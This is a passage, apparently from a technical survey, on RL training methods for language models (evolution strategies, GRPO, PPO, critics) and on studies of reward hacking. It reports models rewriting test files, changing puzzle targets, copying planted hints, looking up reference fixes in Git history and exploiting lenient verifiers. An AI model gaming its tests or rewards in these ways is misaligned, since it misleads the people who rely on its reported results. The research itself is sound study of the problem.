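The noise can still affect other abilities. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, it gained 2.2 points with evolution strategies and lost 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning drop by about 10% during long training on Countdown, even after Countdown accuracy had stopped improving.

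Ba and colleagues argue that large movements need not cause forgetting. Their models moved more than 40 times as far as under GRPO but mostly kept their performance on other tasks. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set of 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so it is hard to separate the effect of large movements from that of overfitting.

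### Did smoothing prevent reward hacking?

The September 2025 team also reported less reward hacking when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give concise answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, regardless of whether the model's answer was correct. They trained on two questions, one of which asked for 3 + 5, and tested on eight others. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 steps, and both methods sampled 30 answers per question.

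GRPO with a weak drift penalty, or none, sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did, despite having no drift penalty. The table gives the mean reward (the best answers earn about 1) and the drift from the starting model, measured as KL divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

| Method | Mean reward | Drift | Hacking in some runs |
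|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The averages exclude runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows describe only GRPO's better runs. There were also few runs. If evolution strategies had a one-in-four chance of hacking in each run, all eight runs in the table would still show no hacking about 10% of the time.

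The result may still be real, but a difference between the objectives is a poor explanation for it. J_σ averages the same reward as J, and in this experiment a meaningless string of the right length earns as much as a correct answer, so neither objective favours correctness.

The team's own explanation is smoothing, because they suggest that a hack is usually a narrow peak surrounded by parameters that earn much less, like the spike in the earlier example, and averaging removes it. But if many nearby models also earn a high reward from meaningless symbols, the hack is like the hill, and smoothing makes it more attractive relative to a correct answer that depends on precise parameters. The team acknowledges that they have no direct evidence for their account of the reward landscape.

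The size of the noise is another reason for doubt. Hoy and colleagues used σ = 0.0015, so a typical perturbation changed the model by only 0.0015 along any one chosen direction. GRPO moved the parameters about 1.0 in its own direction. Smoothing on a scale of 0.0015 is far too fine to hide a peak about 1.0 wide along that direction. The smoothing could matter only through the combined curvature of very many directions, which is possible with billions of parameters.

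Weaker optimisation can't easily explain the conciseness result either, since evolution strategies reached rewards as high as GRPO's. Lower learning rates kept GRPO closer to the starting model but also reduced its reward. However, the rewards of the hacked runs are missing, so those runs may have scored higher. In other experiments, weaker optimisation is a serious possibility. On GSM8K, GRPO improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 7.8 points and evolution strategies improved it by 2.9, so fewer hacks could reflect less training progress.

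Another explanation, suggested by the low drift, is that many policies earn a high reward for conciseness, and evolution strategies reached ones whose answers were still close to the original model's. The team points out that GRPO samples every token at random, so it can produce a strange symbol by chance and reinforce it, whereas evolution strategies vary the whole model at once. That would change which hacks training finds, but not how much reward they earn. But the low drift may not carry over to other tasks. Hoy and colleagues generally found more drift on untrained tasks with evolution strategies than with GRPO, and concluded that the earlier advantage is "not universal".

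Evolution strategies exploit faulty rewards when they find them. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics: Benchmarking Canonical Evolution Strategies for Playing Atari*, used a simpler version that averages the 50 best of 798 perturbed networks, giving higher-ranked networks more weight. In one of their three runs on the game Q\*bert, the network learned to exploit a bug that gave almost unlimited points. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases, reports that this raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The trained network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 433,050, which fits the exploit working in about 8 of them. The exploit was therefore unreliable, but neither random perturbations nor rank-based weights stopped the network from learning it.

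Other kinds of evolutionary search have the same problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs instead of a network's parameters. In one example of reward hacking, a user's program redefined the length of a list.

Researchers could test the smoothing explanation directly, with fairly little compute, by adding noise with σ = 0.001 to the GRPO models that write meaningless symbols and measuring the reward again. If the reward collapses, those models have a low J_σ, and smoothing would explain why evolution strategies avoid them. If the reward survives, their J_σ is about as high as their J, and the explanation must lie in how training searches.

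## What changes when a critic is put back?

Putting a critic back makes the gradient estimate less noisy. If the method also bootstraps from the critic, the average update can deviate from the gradient of expected return. Noise matters most with small batches, so PPO tends to do better on those, and GRPO catches up as batches grow. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and the same number of answers per update, so the methods differed mainly in how they calculated the weights.

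### Alignment and noise scale

Wei and colleagues describe each method's gradient estimate with two numbers. The *alignment*, c, is the cosine of the angle between the average update and the true gradient of expected return. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The *noise scale*, ν, is the variance of the estimate from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B answers,

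expected cosine with the true gradient ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches shrink ν/B but don't change c, so the expected cosine can approach c but not exceed it.

The comparison uses gradient directions because common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's length. Under squared error, GRPO's group mean would count as biased because it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G. Its alignment is still exactly 1 if the method doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards.

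Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. The formula gives these expected cosines:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The two are equal at a batch size of

B* = (c²_PPO ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO ν_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

which is about 2,170 here. If the two alignments are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the crossover may lie beyond any practical batch size.

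Wei and colleagues checked the formula on small networks that control simulated bodies, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged figure learns to run. They measured c and ν with batches of 65,536 episodes and predicted the cosine for six smaller batch sizes, with a median error of 0.003. Between updates 500 and 5,000, every PPO estimator was less aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

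### How a critic can turn the update

When λ is below 1, the critic's errors enter the average update, as noted earlier, and they can even change which action training favours.

Suppose the model has one choice left before it finishes an answer. A careful step leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and a clumsy one 50% of the time, but the critic predicts 55% after the careful step and 65% after the clumsy one. PPO's weight for the step is

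A = (1 − λ) V(next state) + λR − V(current state)

where V is the critic's prediction. On average, the careful step's weight exceeds the clumsy step's by

(1 − λ)(0.55 − 0.65) + λ(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.3λ − 0.1

With λ = 1 the difference is 0.2, which is correct. With λ = 0 it is −0.1, so training makes the clumsy step more likely and lowers expected return. This happens whenever λ is below one third, and a larger batch would reduce the noise in the estimate without correcting its sign.

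The critic keeps learning from real outcomes, so it may correct errors in its value estimates. But the policy changes at the same time, and in HalfCheetah the alignment of heavily bootstrapped PPO got worse during training. *Bringing Value Models Back* describes value estimates as resistant to reward hacking because they serve as a baseline that leaves the expected objective unchanged. They do leave it unchanged at λ = 1, but not in general.

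Bootstrapping is also optional. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of lightly bootstrapped PPO at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic helped there mostly as a baseline.

### The same batch size with and without a critic

The language-model experiments used three levels of bootstrapping. A fixed λ is awkward for long answers. At 0.95, for example, a reward 1,000 tokens away has practically no weight. Wei and colleagues therefore adjusted λ to the length H of the answer:

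λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

At the first token of a long answer, the final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α), however long the answer is. The rest of the weight goes to estimates that use the critic's later predictions. The final reward's weight is 0.005% with heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1), 14% with moderate (α = 0.5), and 51% with light (α = 1.5).

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 10,000 maths problems. The table shows its average percentage accuracy on five benchmarks over three runs per setting. Before training, the model scored 20.0%.

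| Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes. At the two largest, GRPO beat the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and tied with the other two versions. The formula predicts this pattern if heavy bootstrapping lowers alignment.

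Part of PPO's lead in small batches may come from training on more questions per batch. GRPO needs at least two answers to each question, so a batch of four answers covered two questions with GRPO and four with PPO. This is still a benefit of the critic, which lets PPO use a single answer per question.

In the other experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model worked on tasks by typing commands into a terminal, for up to 64 turns per task. A hidden test script scored the result. With batches of 128 and 512 attempts, both versions of PPO led GRPO, by up to 5.9 points. With 2,048 attempts, all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other. The exact size of PPO's lead is uncertain because each setting had only one training run, and the error bars cover repeated testing of the finished model, not repeated training.

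In both language-model experiments, GRPO divided its advantages by the spread of rewards within each group, so its target differed slightly from expected return. This probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the control experiments left out the division and GRPO still improved relative to PPO as batches grew.

### Longer tasks and larger budgets

A critic is more useful in long tasks because the variance of REINFORCE grows with episode length, as Salimans and colleagues also noted. The score at each step averages zero whatever came before it, so scores at different steps are uncorrelated, and the mean squared length of their sum is the sum of their mean squared lengths. If each mean squared length is at most C and the reward is between 0 and 1, the variance over H steps is at most CH. The noise scale can therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the true gradient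 doesn't shrink.

The measurements fit this fairly well. When episodes grew from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum, a simpler task where the agent swings a pole upright. In Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 with 5 actions to 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200 actions.

In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, moderately and lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at a batch size of 65,536, the largest Wei and colleagues tried. The formula doesn't easily explain this. With a noise scale of 4,032, GRPO's expected cosine at that batch size is already 0.97, which leaves little noise for a critic to remove. The noise scale is an average over the part of training before scores level off, so it may understate the noise later on. They also point out that their analysis concerns single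 updates, and the two methods can follow different paths over thousands of them.

A critic takes computation to train and run, so it is worth adding only if it saves more than it uses. In the terminal tasks, moderately bootstrapped PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic beforehand, which all the PPO runs shared. Even if all of that were added to one run, PPO would still use less than half as much computation as GRPO. With 2,048 attempts, however, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

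These budgets apply to one starting model per task and a fixed number of updates. The maths and terminal experiments also differ in many ways besides episode length, so only the control tasks isolate its effect.

### How close a group mean comes to a perfect critic

The theorem by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier helps explain why GRPO can catch up. It compares the leave-one-out method with an *oracle*, a hypothetical algorithm whose baseline is the policy's true success rate on each question.

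Their proof starts by rewriting the update for one question as an average over all pairs of answers i and j:

ĝ = average of ½ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) (∇ log π(yᵢ) − ∇ log π(yⱼ))

Each pair with unequal rewards pushes probability from the worse answer towards the better one, and pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. Statisticians call an average of this kind, of one symmetric function over every pair in a sample, a *U-statistic*. A standard result splits it into three parts: the true gradient, the oracle's sampling error, and an extra error from having to estimate the success rate. The three parts are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is

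oracle's error + a term that shrinks as 1/G²

The oracle's own error shrinks only as 1/G, so the extra term becomes negligible in large groups.

In the one-logit example with a 20% success rate, the variance of the leave-one-out update for a group of G answers is 1 + 0.89/(G − 1) times the oracle's. That is 1.89 times with two answers, 1.13 times with 8 and 1.01 times with 64. With no baseline it is 1.78 times at every group size, so with only two answers the leave-one-out baseline is slightly worse than none.

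Zhou and colleagues found something similar with three versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 arithmetic questions. The error was already close to the oracle's at a group size of 8, and almost indistinguishable from it at 32 or 64.

The main theorems cover GRPO without reused answers, a drift penalty or division by the spread. They require bounded rewards, a mild condition. The claim that the oracle has the lowest possible error among baselines that depend only on the question also requires the squared length of the score to be uncorrelated with the reward for a given question. The one-logit example breaks this condition, because the squared score is 0.64 for a correct answer and 0.04 for a wrong one. That is why a baseline of 0.8 removed all the noise earlier, but using the true success rate of 0.2 did not.

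A second set of theorems says that the finished policy is also asymptotically as good as the oracle's. Here the assumptions are much stronger. One is that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from the best one:

|∇J(θ)|² ≥ 2μ × (best possible return − J(θ))

for some constant μ above zero. This rules out plateaus and poor local optima. It already fails for the one-logit model unless z has a lower limit, because at very low success rates the gradient is almost zero while the gap to the best return is almost 1. The result about the gradient estimate is therefore much more relevant to language models than the one about where training ends.

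The same analysis gives a best group size G for a fixed number of answers N. Larger groups leave room for fewer questions. The error has the form (c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G)/N, where c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between questions and c₃ comes from the extra error in the baseline. The error is smallest at G = √(c₃/c₁), whatever N is. With 1,024 answers per update on GSM8K, groups of 32 usually did best, but most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

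A token-level critic can improve on the oracle, which gives only the success rate at the start of an answer, by updating its estimate as the answer goes well or badly. In the earlier two-turn example, updating the baseline after the first turn reduced the variance in the second from 0.098 to 0.058. Even an infinitely large group can't provide such updates, because its mean describes only the starting question. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that critic-free training already sends some value information back through the network, but their exact result requires a differentiable substitute for sampling tokens.

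### Better critics in 2026

Venkatraman and colleagues note that critic-free methods often do better than methods whose critic fits poorly. Several projects in 2026 therefore tried to improve the critic or make its task easier.

A critic's easiest job is to predict the chance of success from the question alone. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to do this and subtracts its prediction from the reward. Every token in the answer gets the same weight, as in GRPO, but the method needs only one answer per question. The critic is used only as a baseline, so its errors add noise to the gradient estimate but no bias.

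With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 48.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for GRPO with groups of 8 and 44.1% for standard PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.1%, or 58.6% with a smaller critic of 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 57.4% for GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that it matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. The speed is more impressive than the lead of about one point over GRPO, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

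The paper attributes standard PPO's poor result to token-level credit. In its plots, the critic's prediction for a correct answer approaches 1 near the end, so the last tokens get almost no weight. But an accurate critic should do this, because once success is nearly certain, the remaining tokens have little effect on it. The PPO runs used λ = 1, so the critic was only a baseline and couldn't have changed the objective. Noise or instability is a more likely cause of the poor result.

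In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues reviewed 74 of their own runs, with and without real rewards, and counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy collapsed or grew out of control. When they made several updates from each batch, 23 of 29 runs failed. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, and all seven ordinary PPO runs were stable. The runs also differed in batch size, reward and starting model, so the number of updates may not be the only cause. Still, the results suggest that some of the instability people attribute to critics comes from reusing answers.

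Qi and colleagues also train with one answer per question, but keep the critic's prediction at every token. They limit these predictions to the range of possible rewards, train the critic on final outcomes and adjust λ to the answer's length. Across models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, their method matched or beat a group-based method on maths.

*Bringing Value Models Back* makes the critic more capable. Standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had nearly the same error. The paper replaces them with a *generative critic*, a language model that reasons about the partial answer in words before giving a score from 0 to 10. The generative critic's error fell steadily as the model grew. Given two possible next steps, it picked the better one 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard critic.

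Reasoning ability alone isn't enough to estimate a value, because the value depends on which model will finish the answer. Even a very good mathematician may not know how often a particular weak student will recover from a mistake. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job without training, had a squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. The developers trained that critic with REINFORCE, without a second critic, using a reward of 1 − (R − V)². This reward is highest on average when the critic's estimate, V, is the true chance of success.

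An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with this critic averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for PPO with a standard critic and 50.2% for GRPO. Repeated runs confirmed the lead, but each iteration used about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the critic was the best use of the extra computation, which could also have gone into larger GRPO batches.

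A more accurate critic doesn't always produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues compared a critic that saw the reference solution with one that didn't. By the last token, the first explained 97% of the variation in rewards and the second 53%, yet the trained models' validation accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points. Much of the first critic's advantage in accuracy comes late in the answer, when few decisions remain. The flat predictions that Li and colleagues describe in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* are probably a more serious problem, since they hide differences between steps in the middle of an answer.

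### When the critic becomes the reward

All of these methods still take their reward from a checker. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues replaced the checker with a frozen critic while training a 4-billion-parameter model. That critic had been trained on about 560,000 answers with correct labels, so only the later stage of training was label-free.

The critic's raw score didn't work as a reward. In an early run, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The critic's average score rose from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it. Accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points, then by 32 points at step 230. Among answers to the same question with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores, so the policy could raise its reward by writing less.

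Li and colleagues then estimated the length bias from 512 answers, subtracted it and rounded the result to 0 or 1. The rounded reward agreed with the checker on 93.4% of those answers. The table compares several versions on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Training reward | Best score (%) | Final score (%) | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
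| Critic's score, uncorrected | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| Critic's score, corrected for length | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |
| The same, with group-relative weights | 28.3 | 15.8 | +33% |
| Corrected and rounded, mean of three runs | 25.7 | 21.2 | −2% to −7% |
| Real labels, ordinary PPO | 25.0 | 21.7 | About 0 |

Training with the corrected score briefly produced the best model in the study, then one worse than the starting policy. By the end, answers restated their conclusion an average of 68 times. Rounding the score prevented this decline, because an answer whose score already rounds to 1 gets no extra reward for a higher score.

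Across four benchmarks, the rounded reward raised accuracy from 40.0% to 41.1%, and real labels raised it to 41.8%. Li and colleagues describe the rounded reward as matching supervised PPO. But real labels added only 1.8 points in this stage, so the experiment is better evidence that the rounded reward is stable than that it can replace a checker. The rounded reward also became less accurate over time. At the start, it accepted up to 1 percentage point more answers than the checker, and after 300 steps it accepted about 5 points more.

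A critic can score an unfinished answer, which a checker or a group mean can't. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the answers were cut off. The critic still scored them, and the model averaged 47.6% in validation, compared with 46.6% for PPO with real labels under the same limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers finished, and the critic's scores were about 0.4 too high. The model solved more of its training problems within that limit, but its accuracy when allowed longer answers fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

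The same length bias became part of what training maximised because it was in the reward, but it would have been harmless on average in a baseline. The group-relative version in the table used no value baseline, yet it reached a similar peak and then fell about as far. More than 90% of its answers hit the length limit from step 150 onwards, compared with step 231 for the version that kept the critic as a baseline.

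## Does critic-free training still produce reward hacking?

Critic-free training still produces *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward while failing the task it was meant to measure. Researchers have used GRPO and leave-one-out to train models on flawed rewards, and many of the models learned to exploit the flaws, sometimes while getting much worse at the task. If training without a critic didn't favour higher reward, it would have no systematic tendency to make answers that exploit a flaw more common.

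Reward hacking is also a better test of whether training maximises expected return than a rising benchmark score is. In the experiments with random rewards, test scores rose even though expected return couldn't. When a model hacks its reward, the reward rises while task performance often falls, so general improvement in the model can't explain the higher reward.

The earlier derivations predict reward hacking, because the update multiplies the score by the reward R, whatever R measures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that PPO and GRPO optimise the reward signal they receive, so the policy may exploit any gap in it.

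### A verifier that checks two digits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task with a known flaw for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks the answers. The model gets six digits and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits, and it must produce the resulting 12-digit answer. An answer is correct only if all 12 digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with the right last two digits and at least one mistake in the first ten, so a model that copies the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

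The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, sampling eight answers to each of two prompts in every round. The table gives percentages of answers to test prompts, averaged over five runs from each starting model.

| Mixture of correct, copied and rejected examples | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
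|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30/40 | Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| 30/30/40 | After GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| 40/40/20 | Before GRPO | 80.5 | 31.2 | 49.2 |
| 40/40/20 | After GRPO | 98.8 | 0.5 | 98.3 |

Most of the departures from expected return described earlier can't have caused this hacking. The code made at most one update per fresh batch, used a fixed divisor for length and had no drift penalty. It did divide by the spread of each group's rewards, but a hack and a correct answer in the same group still got the same weight. Training came close to the maximum reward.

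A policy that always answered correctly would also have earned the full reward, so the objective doesn't explain why hacks won. The simplest possible model of the policy explains part of it. Suppose the policy has one logit for each of three outcomes, with probability c for a correct answer, h for a hack and 1 − c − h for a rejected answer. The average REINFORCE update raises the logit for correct answers by c(1 − c − h) and the logit for hacks by h(1 − c − h), so

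rate of change of log(h/c) = (1 − c − h)(h − c)

Whichever is more common, hacks or correct answers, grows faster. Hacks started at 39.1% of answers and correct answers at 30.5%. But in this simple model, almost all the growth in hacks would come from replacing rejected answers, and about 30% of answers would still be correct when acceptance reached 99%.

The rest of the fall to 2.2% probably comes from shared parameters. Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for hacks to make up a growing share of accepted answers. It includes a term they call leakage, which occurs when an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers.

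They also used exact gradients to simulate training small policies that choose from a fixed list of answers. Every simulation began with two thirds of answers accepted. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A flawed reward therefore doesn't make hacking inevitable, at least within a limited amount of training.

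The reward curve can't show which of these is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that the whole training record, including gradients and probabilities, would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, correctness on the 30/30/40 mixture rose to 95.2%.

### Learning to hack from a few examples

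Moya and colleagues deliberately taught their model the hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model sees only a few hacks, or none, before reinforcement learning.

The task is the Countdown number puzzle, set up as a small programming exercise. The model gets one file for its solution and another that tests the solution, and it can edit both. It earns a reward if the test passes, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. The model can pass the test by writing an expression that reaches the target number, or it can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and did not use the result in training.

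Eight off-the-shelf models were first trained directly with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, even though the same loophole was available to them.

The researchers then took the models that hadn't hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before running GRPO. They kept only solutions that passed the tests, which is common practice. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and its cheats passed too. About 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

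At the start of GRPO, the fine-tuned models still almost never hacked, but most learned to exploit the tests within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 85.0% of its answers with ordinary sampling, and in 96.3% when it always output the most likely token. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, which stayed below 20%.

A few examples can matter this much because the model learns only from answers it samples. Suppose training uses 256 answers per step. Over 100 steps, a model that initially hacks once in a thousand answers would produce about 26 hacks even if its hacking rate didn't change, and each would get a positive weight whenever some other answers in its group failed. A model that hacks once in a million answers would probably produce none, so the loophole would have no effect on its training, even though the expected return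 of a hack is the same for both models.

The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama 3.2 3B, which had shown little hacking before, reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three levels. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were.

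The two kinds of training also led to different hacks. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. We would expect this difference if training reinforces whichever hack the model happens to produce. The difference doesn't show that either model wanted reward or had any idea of it.

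### Loopholes in maths problems and code repositories

Leave-one-out training can also produce reward hacking. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used it to train models on maths problems with one of two loopholes. In some runs, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it looked like a problem number. In others, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.

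Models learned to exploit both loopholes. With the second, one model calculated 22 and then submitted −22. With the first, a model's reasoning could look like ordinary self-correction, but its answers failed when the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one. They also disguised the hint as a calculation, for example writing 3×3+3 instead of 12. This slowed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct down, but its reward eventually approached 1 at every difficulty level they tried.

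These experiments show that leave-one-out training can find a loophole and keep raising the reward. We can't use them to estimate how often it leads to hacking, because Wang and colleagues kept training each model until it earned more reward than a model trained without the loophole. Drift from the starting model grew in much the same way with and without hacking, so measuring drift alone wouldn't have exposed the hacking.

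Wang and colleagues detect hacks by cutting a model's reasoning short at different points and measuring how early it can already earn the reward. A model that relies on a loophole can earn it early. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO, this measure rose along with the reward, as it had with leave-one-out. The result is good evidence that the GRPO model also used the loophole, but it doesn't show whether one method produces hacks more often than the other.

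Researchers planted the loopholes in all these experiments, which makes the results easier to interpret but less like ordinary training. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, found unintended loopholes. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs in Python repositories, and used tests to check each fix. During training, some agents looked up the reference solution instead of working out a fix. They searched the repository's Git history, or downloaded the original source code with command-line tools, Python's package installer or its networking libraries.

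He and colleagues then disabled Git and blocked most network access. They don't say how often the agents had cheated or whether training made cheating more common, so the starting model may have cheated just as often. The case still shows that ordinary coding tasks can contain several ways to get an unearned reward. With the safeguards in place, training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, from 41.8% to 56.4%.

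### How soon does hacking take over?

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on timing, from 325 GRPO runs on programming problems. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and two loopholes. In one, the prompt says a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show it, so the model can write its own version that accepts anything. In the other, a program earns full reward if it passes the examples shown in the prompt, so the model can hard-code their answers.

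The researchers define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. This is consistent with the Countdown results, where a little exposure made a large difference, because the starting rate matters most when it is close to zero. Once the model produces some hacks, the rest of the training recipe can matter more.

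The onset of reward hacking changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct answers are available to compete with the hacks. Problem orders they chose with the help of a simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

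Sampling more answers per problem also tended to make reward hacking start earlier. If one answer in a thousand is a hack, 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain at least one, compared with 6.2% of groups of 64. GRPO's division by the spread may add to the effect, because larger groups give more weight to rare successes, whether they are correct answers or hacks. If the model can't solve the problem honestly, the formula from the section on GRPO gives this problem a weight of 3.9 in groups of 16 and 7.8 in groups of 64.

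When hacking starts also depends partly on chance. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same settings, the average error was 24%. So one run hacking earlier than another is weak evidence about the method that produced it.

Some settings seem to have avoided onset, the point at which hacking becomes dominant, within the training budget. The researchers assign the final training step to any run that never reaches onset. The prediction errors were exactly zero for one set of ten runs with a lower learning rate, which suggests that none of the ten reached onset. Those runs also had no critic and trained on the same flawed reward.

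### The same flawed reward with different algorithms

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three critic-free methods on one deliberately bad reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. The task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured the percentage of answers that counted as hacks.

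| Method | Hacking rate across model sizes (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48 to 53 |
| Leave-one-out | 67 to 68 |
| DAPO | 67.2 at 2 billion parameters, 48.5 at 4 billion, 45.5 at 8 billion |

All three methods hacked heavily. The rates may be well below 100% partly because refusing is the right response to a risky question. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, and suggest that its division by the spread dilutes extreme rewards. But the highest-reward policy is the same for all three methods, which is to write the phrase every time. With the smallest model, leave-one-out reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. GRPO may therefore have hacked less only because it had made less progress towards that policy, in which case longer training would shrink its advantage.

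Dividing by the spread of the rewards does not reliably prevent hacking either. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes training models to translate into Chinese, with an automatic score as part of the reward. A Llama model learned to exploit the score by writing in other languages, whether it was trained with GRPO or with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. Both trained models scored well below the original in a separate evaluation. With a Qwen model, both methods improved the translations, so here the starting model mattered more than the division.

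Models trained with PPO also exploit flawed rewards. According to *Better Call Reward* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that when PPO trains a policy against a learned reward model, the learned reward keeps rising as the policy moves away from its starting point, but true performance improves at first and then declines. *Better Call Reward* found the same general pattern on legal questions with GRPO, which has no critic. This suggests that the pattern doesn't require a critic, but the two studies' tasks and rewards differed too much to show whether a critic makes it stronger or weaker.

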